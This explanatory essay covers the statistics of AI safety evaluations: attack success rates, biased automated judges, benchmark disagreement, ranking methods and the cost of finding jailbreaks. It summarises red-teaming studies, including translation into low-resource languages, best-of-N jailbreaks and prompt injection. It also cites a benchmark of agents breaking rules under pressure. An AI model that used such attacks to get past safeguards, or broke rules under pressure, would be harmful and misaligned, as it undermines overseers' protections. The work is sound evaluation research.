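The strongest attack in a test may still be far weaker than the strongest possible one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an attack's best configuration failed on some prompts where other configurations succeeded, so a developer who fixes only the weakness that the best configuration exposes may leave others open. In Jain and colleagues' battles, the best single attacker found 24 distinct inputs that worked against Gemini, while all three attackers together found 53, though in three times as many battles.

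Defenders that look very different after one attack attempt can also be almost indistinguishable after ten. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition against 22 models. With a single query, attacks from a selected set caused violations on 20% to 60% of the tested behaviors, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) takes another approach and estimates the dollar cost of a successful attack.

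### What no successes in thirty rounds can show

On the ACEA platform, Shen and colleagues ran one attacker for thirty rounds against each tested combination of defense and target model. Their weakest defense had an attack success rate of 0.000 on one target and 0.700 on another. The platform hadn't recorded which models these were, but judging from its logs, the first appears to have been Gemini 2.5 Pro and the second Ministral 3B, a much smaller model.

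The test clearly separated the defenses on the small model. The attacker succeeded in 19 and 21 of 30 rounds against the two versions of a minimal filter, and in none against the two versions of a three-stage filter. On the model that appears to be Gemini, the attacker succeeded once in 120 rounds against all four defenses combined. A comparison on that model can't show which defense is better, because the model refuses nearly everything on its own.

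An attack that never succeeds in testing can still have a substantial true success rate. If it succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent rounds is (1 − p)^n. For 30 rounds, this chance falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so the data are compatible with any true rate up to roughly 10%. The upper limit is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 rounds without a success.

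The limit is much higher when the results are split into small cells. Jain and colleagues had five battles for each combination of scenario, attacker and defender, and their 95% interval for zero successes in five battles extends up to 43%. They warn against treating such zeros as evidence of robustness.

Even the 10% limit assumes that rounds are independent. Shen and colleagues ran the same attacker, defense and target three times and got success rates of 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. If every round had the same 13% chance of success, a run of 30 would have no successes only 1.4% of the time. The variance among the three runs is about 3.5 times what independent rounds would produce, a ratio called the design effect. If that estimate is right, 30 rounds give about as much information as nine independent ones, and zero successes in nine rounds are compatible with a true rate of almost 30%. Three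 runs are far too few to estimate the design effect well, but they give good reason to doubt a zero from a single run.

### Attackers that learn from earlier rounds

One likely reason for the variation is that ACEA gives the attacker hints from earlier rounds. An attacker that finds a weakness early can exploit it for the rest of the run, while one that finds nothing may finish with zero. The rounds of one run therefore form a cluster, like prompts from one template.

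Jain and colleagues found that attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, but none of 36 when they couldn't. The limit was 15 attempts in both cases. A defender's perfect record against attackers with no memory is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against attackers that adapt.

When attackers learn, the evaluator should count whole battles instead of rounds and start each battle with a fresh attacker. If the attacker carries its memory from one battle to the next, even the battles aren't independent. The defender's memory can also affect who wins. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 31 of 54 battles when the defender saw each message in isolation and 17 of 54 when it could see earlier messages.

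Attacks developed against one defender tend to work better against it than against others. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67% of trials succeeded against the original model but only 12% against a different one. A fixed set of attacks found by testing model A will therefore tend to make model B look safer than A, even if new attackers would do equally well against both.

Defenders can also improve between events. Sahai and colleagues attribute the large changes in team rankings from one Amazon tournament to the next to defenders training on attacks from previous rounds. Fitting one set of ratings to all the tournaments would average in results from versions of the systems that no longer exist.

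### Unbeaten defenders have no finite score

If a defender has never lost, raising its estimated strength always makes the observed results more probable, so no finite estimate fits best. The software either reports an error or stops at an arbitrary large number. In the third Amazon tournament, D2 lost none of its 200 conversations with attacker 5, but its score is still finite because it lost to other attackers. In general, finite scores exist only if, for every way of dividing the systems into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

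A common fix is to add a small number of imaginary results, such as half a win for each side. After 30 rounds without a loss, this gives the defender odds of 30.5 to 0.5, or a lead of 714 Elo points over its attacker. After 300 rounds, the lead is 1,112 points. The increase comes entirely from more testing, so if two defenders are unbeaten, the one that played more rounds will rank higher.

Competitions have had to settle such ties by other rules. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes ranking attackers and defenders separately. If defenses tied even on the attackers' total score against them, the one that had gone unbroken the longest won. If several were still unbroken at the end, the organizers could divide the prizes according to simplicity, usefulness and the models defended. A safety ranking is more informative if it lists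 unbeaten defenders as tied and gives the upper limit on each one's loss rate, which is about 10% after 30 independent rounds and 1% after 300.

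## Errors that more comparisons do not remove

Margins of error cover only random error, which shrinks with more comparisons. Systematic error is built into every comparison, so it stays the same size however many there are. It can come from the judge, the test settings, or measuring something other than safety.

### A biased judge makes the wrong order more certain

Suppose model A is slightly safer than model B, so a perfect judge would prefer it in 53% of decisive comparisons. The actual judge has a taste for B's style. It awards B 15% of the comparisons that A should win, but awards A only 5% of those that B should win. A's expected share of wins is then

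0.53 × 0.85 + 0.47 × 0.05 = 47.4%

The bias costs A 5.6 points, nearly twice its true gap of 3 points, so B appears to be safer.

| Comparisons | Chance that B finishes ahead | Chance that B's lead is statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

After about 80 comparisons, the random error is already as small as the bias, so extra comparisons mostly measure the judge's preferences. An evaluator with 100 comparisons will probably call the result inconclusive, but one with 10,000 will almost certainly publish the wrong order with a narrow margin of error.

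The biased judge is wrong in about 10% of comparisons. If another judge is also wrong 10% of the time, but its mistakes favor neither model, A's expected share is 52.4%. The order is still right, although showing it takes about 56% more comparisons than with an error-free judge. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a judge's overall accuracy whether its rankings are safe to use.

Bootstrap margins don't reveal the problem either. As *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* points out, resampling a model's comparisons reproduces whatever bias they contain. Its example is Arena-Hard, a benchmark that scores models by their win rate against a fixed opponent. Gemini 2.5 won 79.0% of the time according to one judge and 49.1% according to another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The published margins were 2 and 2.5 points.

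### Rewording the judge's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* measured how much a judge's instructions can change a safety ranking. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers under twelve prompts. All the prompts used one definition of harm, but they differed in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim assessment or a single overall verdict, and in whether they told the judge it was a safety expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

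Rewording could move a model's harmful rate by 10.8 points on average within a single combination of design choices, whereas each design choice shifted the average rate by only two or three points.

The rankings changed less between prompts than the rates did, because a strict prompt raises the harmful rate of most models together. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.89 between two prompts' rankings. With six models, two prompts ordered fewer than one of the 15 pairs differently on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest.

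Most reversals were in the middle of the ranking. Sonnet 4.6 ranked safer than GLM-5 under nine prompts, tied with it under one, and ranked less safe under two. Sonnet was judging its own answers here, which is a reason to doubt its lead.

Copyright requests caused most of the disagreement. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4 points. A clearer rule on when a paraphrase of protected text counts as harmful would probably improve this ranking more than thousands of extra answers would.

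In a second experiment with three judge models, the average agreement fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs out of 15. The judges received different prompts, so the disagreement may come from the models, the wording of the prompts, or both. Neither experiment used human labels, so the results show that the judges disagree but not which one is right.

Rankings also depend on how the evaluator counts answers that are neither harmful nor a clear refusal. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) studied small language models on tests that give such ambiguous answers half a point. For 16 models on HarmBench, GPT-4o labeled 55% of answers ambiguous. They recalculated the ranking with these answers counted as safe, counted as harmful, given partial credit or excluded. A model's best and worst ranks were 7.4 places apart on average, or 4.5 with a Llama model as the judge. On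 Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts, at most 6% of answers were ambiguous and ranks moved by about one place.

Ambiguous labels were most common for incoherent or off-topic answers. A model can therefore get half credit for safety because it is too weak to follow the request, and running more prompts would only measure that weakness more precisely.

### Judges of attacked models

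Attacks make judging harder because they produce unusual answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave to direct harmful requests and to several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four automated judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier, for example, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Such differences can make a ranking favor one model over another.

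However, the title overstates how inaccurate judges are across a whole benchmark. People labeled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the flag in 22% of cases. The sample left out the many plain refusals, which any judge should get right. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to contested answers, though these largely determine an attack's success rate.

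False alarms also accumulate when an attack gets many attempts and needs only one success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success is 63% after 100 attempts and practically 100% after 1,000, so more data makes the error larger. The study's best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved it from the highest success rate of all the attacks to the lowest.

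The choice of scorer can even move an attack from first to last in a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when the scorer looked for refusal phrases. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when a Qwen3 model scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

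On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English. They contained no refusal, so the phrase scorer counted them as successes. In this case, the scorers measured two different things, whether the model refused and whether it gave useful help.

The number of attempts also mattered. An attack that rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in science fiction by 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack had up to 25 attempts and the science fiction attack had one. When each had up to five attempts, the science fiction attack won by 66% to 16%, although the rewriting attack also had fewer starting points in that test.

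These reversals are between attacks rather than between the models attacked, and Vicuna was the most vulnerable of the three models under every scorer. The researchers didn't test the differences for significance or validate the Qwen3 scorer, so the study is better evidence that scorers disagree than that any one of them is accurate.

### Test settings can produce every possible order

Even with a fixed judge, an evaluator must choose how to present the questions and how the models produce their answers. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) varied these choices for Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. One of their benchmarks was XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

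They tested 48 settings on XSTest, which combined the following choices:

- four ways of wording the task
- zero, three or five worked examples in the prompt
- three levels of randomness in the model's sampling
- a score based on either the written answer or the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers (this second method used only the non-random level)

Three models can be ranked in six orders, and all six appeared. Five still appeared after excluding the most random sampling level.

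The six orders weren't equally common. For any pair of models on XSTest, the less common order appeared in at most 29% of the settings. The study counts any difference, however small, as a reversal, so near-ties could account for some of the orders. It shows that an evaluator could pick settings to get a desired result, but not that an ordinary choice of settings is likely to give the wrong result.

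The study used only three small models, compressed to run on consumer hardware, and one fixed sample of 295 XSTest questions. It tested no closed models or jailbreaks. It measured excessive refusal, which is a different failing from helping with harm. Larger models may be more or less sensitive.

A separate check in *SafetyRepro* suggests that the choice of software can also matter. *SafetyRepro* ran Qwen-2.5-7B on nominally the same tests in three popular evaluation packages. The model's scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and by 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. Each package drew its own questions, and the packages scored different things under the same benchmark name, so these gaps cannot be attributed to any single setting.

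More questions would make the ranking under each setting more precise, but would not make the rankings agree across settings. When the model will run with a known system prompt and sampling method, those are the right settings to use. Otherwise, an evaluator can choose a range of reasonable settings before seeing any results and report how often each ranking occurs.

### Preferred answers are not always safer

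Votes for the better answer can also reflect qualities other than safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two anonymous answers to a medical question. The same clinicians scored both answers from −2 to +2 on safety criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy.

| Criterion | Preferred answer better | Equal | Preferred answer worse |
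|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Managing uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Depending on the criterion, 39% to 46% of preferred answers scored no better than the rejected one, though very few scored worse. When the harmlessness scores differed, the clinician preferred the less harmful answer 93% of the time. That figure may overstate the agreement, because someone who has just chosen an answer may also score it generously.

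Equal scores alone can put the less safe model ahead. Suppose two models' answers are equally harmful in 42% of comparisons, and B wins 60% of those because its answers are longer. In the rest, A's answer is less harmful 55% of the time, and the less harmful answer always wins. A is safer, but it wins only 49% of all comparisons. With enough votes, B would have a clear lead on the leaderboard.

Length seemed to influence the votes, since the preferred answers tended to be longer. Together with ratings for clarity and completeness, length explained the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. Style and safety overlap here, because a complete medical answer may be safer than one that leaves out a warning.

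In the full data set of 26,804 votes, the most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, 18.0%. The second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rate of 7.2%. The models didn't all answer the same cases, so these figures don't establish which one is safer, but they do show why Elhassan and colleagues want failure rates published alongside preference rankings. They warn that more votes can make people more confident in a leaderboard without making it a measure of safety.

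### Do safety benchmarks disagree because they are unreliable?

Safety benchmarks can rank the same models very differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks for tool-using agents. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will do something harmful when asked. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent will break rules under pressure to meet a target.

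The table gives the rate of unsafe behavior for four of the models. One model couldn't complete AgentHarm.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

The researchers measured agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, and they would agree at least this well 94% of the time (p = 0.94). If tied models share a rank, the published rates give a W of about 0.19, which is still no sign of agreement.

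Some of this disagreement surely reflects distinct kinds of safety. Grok was by far the most likely to carry out harmful tasks but the least vulnerable on AgentDojo, and both differences from GPT-5.4 are much too large to be chance. Obeying a malicious user and obeying a malicious web page are different failures, so the same model need not be worst at both. AgentDojo's rankings were also consistent across four of its five simulated workplaces, with Kendall's tau between 0.76 and 0.92. An unreliable test wouldn't produce such consistent rankings, although a flaw common to all the workplaces could.

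Other parts of the disagreement look more like weak measurement. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every time on one and never on the other. InjecAgent gave ten of the twelve models a score of zero, so it cannot rank those ten against each other. On AgentHarm, nine of the eleven models failed between two and eight of the 50 tasks, close enough that chance could easily reorder them. Random error of this kind would lower the agreement even between two tests of the same thing.

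The low concordance could therefore mean that the safety benchmarks are unreliable or that the three kinds of safety they cover are unrelated. To tell which, researchers would need at least two benchmarks for each kind, with enough tasks and enough spread in the scores. High agreement within each kind and low agreement between kinds would suggest that the kinds are distinct. Here only prompt injection has two benchmarks, and one of them barely distinguishes the models.

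### Human labels and several judges

An evaluator can correct a biased automated judge without having people label every comparison. People label a random sample, and the evaluator adds the average difference on that sample (human verdict minus automated verdict) to the automated result. In the opening example, this adds about 5.6 points to A's 47.4% and restores its lead.

The correction needs fewer human labels than a purely human test because the judge is right about 90% of the time, so the difference between its verdicts and human verdicts varies much less than the human verdicts do. With plenty of automated verdicts, about 870 human labels give an 80% chance of showing that A is safer. A test using only human verdicts needs about 2,180 for the same chance.

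The human-labeled sample has to include the models and attacks being compared, since a judge's errors can differ between them. It must also include answers that the judge marked safe. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people saw only flagged answers, so their labels can correct for attacks wrongly counted as successful but not for successful attacks that the judge missed. Labelers also have biases, and if they prefer longer answers, the correction will reproduce that preference.

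Adding automated judges works well only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. One judge was right only 17% of the time when the other three had all misjudged an answer. Using several judges still helps find disputed answers that people should check, but their agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct.

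A panel of judges can reduce one bias, models' tendency to favor their own answers. For the ODCV-Bench results, Li, Fung and colleagues used the median of four judges and excluded any judge from the same family as the model being judged.

### Calibrating Elo scores against human votes

The method in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, from June 2026, corrects automated Elo scores and gives them intervals that allow for systematic error. The judge grades both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and s is the average difference between the two answers' grades. An ordinary fit would count any positive difference as a full win. This method instead converts it into a probability:

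P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

The researchers choose β so that these probabilities match human votes on other models. With β = 0.5, a one-point lead counts as a 62% chance of winning and a four-point lead as 88%. The Bradley-Terry fit then uses these probabilities in place of wins and losses.

They tested the method on 55 models from Arena with eight different judges, each time leaving out the human votes for the model they were scoring. Calibration reduced the average gap between a model's estimated Elo score and its human Elo score from 45.9 points to 17.9. Most of the improvement came from correcting the ordinary fit's exaggeration of the differences between models, which had rated strong ones too high and weak ones too low. The rankings hardly changed, so calibration isn't a remedy for a judge that puts two models in the wrong order.

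The intervals come from a technique called conformal prediction:

1. For models that have both human and automated scores, the researchers divide the distance between the two by the automated score's bootstrap standard error.
2. They find the multiple, q, that covers about 90% of these models.
3. A new model's interval is its automated score plus or minus q standard errors.

The multiple comes from the judge's disagreements with human votes, so the interval includes the judge's typical systematic error as well as sampling noise. In tests, the intervals contained the human score 92% to 96% of the time. Their typical width was 74 to 143 points, depending on the judge. Even a 74-point interval is about ±37 points, and a 37-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 55%, so the method can't separate close models.

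The 90% guarantee holds on average across models and assumes that new models resemble those used for calibration. If a model has an unusual style or exploits the judge's weaknesses, its score could fall outside its interval much more often.

All these results concern general preference, not safety. Calibrating to Arena votes reproduces whatever the human voters reward, so it can't produce a measure of harmlessness. Calibrating for safety would need human safety verdicts on dozens of models, and new verdicts whenever the models or attacks changed substantially.

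## Other ways to report a safety ranking

Evaluators can report their comparisons without reducing them to one Elo score per model. The alternatives differ in what they report when the results contain a cycle and in how many comparisons they need. A good test case is the earlier cycle, in which A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%.

### A table of win rates

The most direct alternative is to publish a table of every pair's win rate with its margin of error, and to put each model's Borda score at the end of its row. Readers can then see the cycle. The Borda scores are 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C.

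Those scores depend on which models are in the pool, so the evaluator should declare the pool before collecting results. With the full table, readers can also average over only the rivals they care about, which they can't do with a list of Elo scores.

Estimating one pair's win rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 decisive comparisons, so a full table for ten models takes about 17,000. Borda scores with the same margin need only about 1,900 in total, because each one averages a model's win rates against all nine opponents. With 1,900 comparisons, the individual win rates have margins of about 15 points, which is too wide to reveal a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time.

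Most safety comparisons end in ties, so each cell of the table can list wins, ties and losses separately. A single win rate doesn't show how rarely the models differ.

### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues propose ranking AI systems with voting rules from election theory. Each task or comparison counts as a vote on the systems, and the rule combines the votes into a ranking. The evaluator decides how much weight each task gets.

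Copeland's method gives a model one point for every rival it beats more than half the time, and half a point for every exact tie. A model that beats all its rivals, known as a Condorcet winner, therefore always comes first. In the earlier example of five sporting events, Elo gave A and C the same rating, although C usually finished ahead of both others. Copeland's method gives C two points, A one and B none. But in the cycle, each model beats exactly one rival, so all three tie.

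Ranked pairs, a method from 1987, breaks a cycle at its weakest point:

1. List the pairs from the largest majority to the smallest.
2. Accept each result in turn, unless it would complete a cycle with results already accepted.
3. Read the order off the accepted results.

For the test case, this means accepting A over B and B over C, then rejecting C over A. The resulting order is A, B, C, even though C beats A 60% of the time. Someone choosing only between A and C should ignore this ranking.

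Both methods depend on correctly identifying which model wins each pair. If every majority in a pool of ten models is as narrow as 55%, it takes about 930 comparisons per pair, or 42,000 in total, to have a 95% chance of getting all 45 winners right. When there is a cycle, ranked pairs also depends on correctly ordering the majorities by size. With 100 comparisons per pair, it would put the wrong model first in the test case about one time in eight. Around 170 per pair would reduce that to one in 20.

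There is some evidence that voting rules can predict game results better than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues ranked human players of the board game Diplomacy from about 28,000 games and tested the rankings on 3,000 others. Copeland's method had the lowest error, significantly lower than Elo's, but Borda's error was significantly higher than Elo's. These results may not apply to safety tests, which are very different from a seven-player negotiation game.

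Voting by task also ignores how much the models differ on each task, which matters more for safety than for games. Suppose one model fails on 1% of weapons prompts, 1% of fraud prompts and 50% of self-harm prompts, while another fails on 2% of each. The first model wins two of the three topics, so a vote by topic would rank it as safer.

### Lotteries and Nash averages

Another family of methods treats the results as a game in which two players each pick a model and want theirs to win. A maximal lottery is a random way of picking that no opponent can beat on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In the cycle, it picks A and C 40% of the time each and B 20%. Each model's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so B gets the least because A and C are the most evenly matched.

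The models with a nonzero probability in the lottery form a natural top tier. Lanctot and colleagues produce a full ranking by removing that tier and repeating the calculation. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks such as web shopping and database use, the first six tiers each contained one model and the seventh contained two.

Balduzzi and colleagues define a similar game in which the payoff is the log-odds of winning. Several mixtures of models may be unbeatable, so they choose the one that spreads its weight most evenly, called the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium. A model's Nash average is its expected log-odds against an opponent drawn from that mixture. In the cycle, the weights are almost the same as in the lottery, and all three models have a Nash average of zero.

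The table applies each method to the cycle, assuming equal schedules, and then adds a second copy of C:

| Method | A, B and C | With a second copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | A first, then B, C | B first, then A, C |
| Borda score | A first, then B, C | B first, then A, C |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | B first, then C, A |
| Ranked pairs | A first, then B, C | A first, then B, C |
| Maximal lottery | A 40%, B 20%, C 40% | A 40%, B 20%, both copies of C 40% together |
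| Nash average | All tied | All tied |

Exact copies of a model do not affect the last three methods. In real data this is only approximately true, because two copies get slightly different results by chance, and the copy with the better results may receive all the weight.

Lotteries and Nash averages are also very sensitive to errors in close pairings. With 100 comparisons per pair, B's share of the lottery could be anywhere from 1% to 33% just because of uncertainty about C's win rate against A. With 1,000 per pair, the range is 15% to 25%.

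The equilibrium changes abruptly when two models are almost evenly matched. If C beat A just over half the time instead of 60%, A and C would share almost all the weight equally, and all three models would have a Nash average of zero. If C beat A just under half the time, A would get all the weight, and B's Nash average would drop to the equivalent of −147 Elo points. Even a thousand comparisons often give the wrong winner when two models are this close, so B's score could easily be off by 147 points.

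Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge these jumps and prove a weaker guarantee. If a mixture is unbeatable under the estimated log-odds, it can lose by at most the largest estimation error under the true log-odds. Good estimates therefore make the mixture nearly unbeatable, but the individual weights and scores may still be far off.

Nash averaging can also rank models by their scores on tasks. It treats the ranking as a game in which one player chooses a model and the other chooses the tasks that are hardest for it. On AgentBench, GPT-4 came first under every voting method that Lanctot and colleagues tried. Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the one task where GPT-4 wasn't best, and the rest on a household task, which left GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo. Weighting tasks this way may be reasonable when a safety test is meant to find weaknesses, but here it discarded the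 results from the other six tasks.

Later work tries to keep ratings immune to copies in more complicated games. Liu and colleagues show that duplicating an option can change the maximum-entropy equilibrium in a game that isn't strictly competitive. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by rating a model on how much a player would lose, on average, by switching to it from an equilibrium. It selects the equilibrium that makes the largest gain from switching as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

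One method treats a benchmark as a game between two players who choose models and a third who chooses tasks that separate them. On LiveBench, which has 18 tasks, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first because each was strong on different tasks. A safety evaluator could replace the tasks with harm categories. The method would then emphasize the categories that best separate the leading models, which may not be the ones where failures do the most damage.

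A lottery can also jump when the mix of users or prompts changes slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models and two groups of voters, in which the model a group prefers in each pairing wins 80% of that group's votes. English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3. Spanish-speaking voters agree on the first two pairings but prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. When 49% of the votes are English, models 1 and 3 each get about half the lottery, but at 51% model 1 gets all of it.

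Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose choosing the mixture of models with the best win rate under the least favorable plausible mix of voters. When they divided Arena votes into four language groups, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Harm categories could again replace languages, but each category would need enough comparisons to estimate its own table of win rates.

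### Several rankings or a small portfolio

If users or prompts differ systematically, an evaluator can publish several rankings, or a shortlist that includes something suitable for each large group. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) shows why pairwise win rates are not enough to choose such a shortlist. In its first example, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equal groups each rank the models in a different order. The win rates are the same in both examples, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives the same ranking, with a, b and c on top, even though those are the last three choices of the 40% group in the first example.

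In the second example, every user's favorite is in the top three, but in the first, 40% of users rank those three models below all the others. Haghtalab and colleagues call a list of k models locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. The list a, b, c is not locally stable in the first example, because 40% of users prefer f to all three and the limit is 33%.

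Checking stability requires several votes from each person because it depends on how the same person compares several models. The method from Haghtalab and colleagues needs a number of comparisons per user roughly proportional to k, the number of models on the list, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, it guarantees only that the share of users who prefer a model outside the list is at most about 16/k, which rules nothing out for lists of 16 models or fewer. They report much better stability in experiments based on Arena data. A benchmark that grades every model on every prompt needs no extra votes, because each prompt can be treated as a user with a complete ranking.

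*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) looked for groups of users with conflicting preferences in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. Rankings differed greatly between languages. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. The paper also reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair. This is weaker evidence of conflict than it sounds, because the same would happen if all users had the same tastes and the better model in each pair won 64% of the time.

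They then searched for a small portfolio of rankings such that, for each vote, at least one gives the actual winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single global ranking. This measure is generous because it counts whichever ranking fits after the vote is known. A ranking with very large gaps between models, paired with its exact reverse, would cover every decisive vote but would not help predict any of them. A fairer test would use the prompt's language or topic to choose a ranking beforehand, then score it on new votes.

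Moondra and colleagues also selected a portfolio of six models that covered twice as many votes as the six highest-ranked models. Such a portfolio makes sense for helpfulness, since users can pick the model they like. But it can reduce safety if a company offers all six models, because an attacker can pick the one that is weakest on a given request.

Ranking the models separately on each topic avoids this problem and would show the conflicting orders behind the test-case cycle. But 12 topics need 12 times as many comparisons as one overall ranking with the same margins.

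### Failure rates

An evaluator can instead report each model's failure rate, which doesn't require head-to-head comparisons. Each model answers the same prompts, a judge decides whether each answer is a failure, and the evaluator publishes the share of failures with an uncertainty interval. Failure rates can't rank models in a cycle (A above B, B above C, C above A), and adding or removing other models doesn't change them.

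Failure rates are also needed to decide whether A, B or C is safe enough to deploy. A comparison shows only which answer was better, so the three models could form the same cycle whether they each failed on 1% of prompts or on 30%.

The number of judgments rises in proportion to the number of models. With ten models and 1,000 prompts, judging each answer separately takes 10,000 judgments, whereas comparing every pair of answers to each prompt would take 45,000. If a model fails on 20 of the 1,000 prompts, its failure rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. A model that fails on 40 has an interval from 3.0% to 5.4%. These intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is statistically significant, so the evaluator should also publish a direct test of each important difference.

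Models tested on different numbers of prompts are easy to misrank. A model with no failures in 30 prompts has a lower observed rate than one with two failures in 1,000. But the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% for the first model and only 0.6% for the second. Ranking models by this upper limit stops a model from coming first just because it was tested on few prompts.

Failure rates require a clear definition of failure, and they count a slightly harmful answer the same as a disastrous one unless the evaluator reports severity separately. When nearly every model has a failure rate close to zero, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures. Head-to-head comparisons can still distinguish such models, but the differences may be in tone instead of safety.

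### The cost of breaking a safeguard

Attack success rates depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. An evaluator can instead measure the cost of a successful attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimates for four models ranged from $58 to more than $14,000.

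With such a wide spread, the order of the extremes is fairly reliable even if the estimates are rough. But the top figure is only a lower bound. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the models, so it can't tell which of them is stronger. It describes the leaderboard as a floor, not a certificate of safety, because other attacks could be cheaper.

Costs also have sampling error. If successes come at random at a steady rate and the first one comes after $58 of searching, the true average cost could be from about $16 to $2,300. Averaging over 100 successes reduces the margin to about 20%. If a search finds nothing, the average cost is probably at least a third of the amount spent. The same reasoning gives the upper limit of 3/n on the success rate after n rounds without a success.

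In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half the harmful requests in a set. They ran three kinds of attack on models from the Tulu and Qwen families, with up to ten queries per request. Model rankings on this measure agreed almost perfectly between HarmBench and JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 depending on the attack.

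That agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because some JailbreakBench requests come from HarmBench and both benchmarks used the same judge and attacks. The models also ranged from one with no safety training to much more resistant ones, which makes a consistent order easier to find. Ordinary attack success rates agreed nearly as well, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

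The computation an attack requires is also hard to compare across models of different sizes, because larger models take more computation to run. A gradient-based attack took 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, but the largest model is about 15 times the size, so most of the increase may reflect size rather than better safeguards. The success rate after ten steps fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, so the largest was more resistant, but by much less than a factor of 20.

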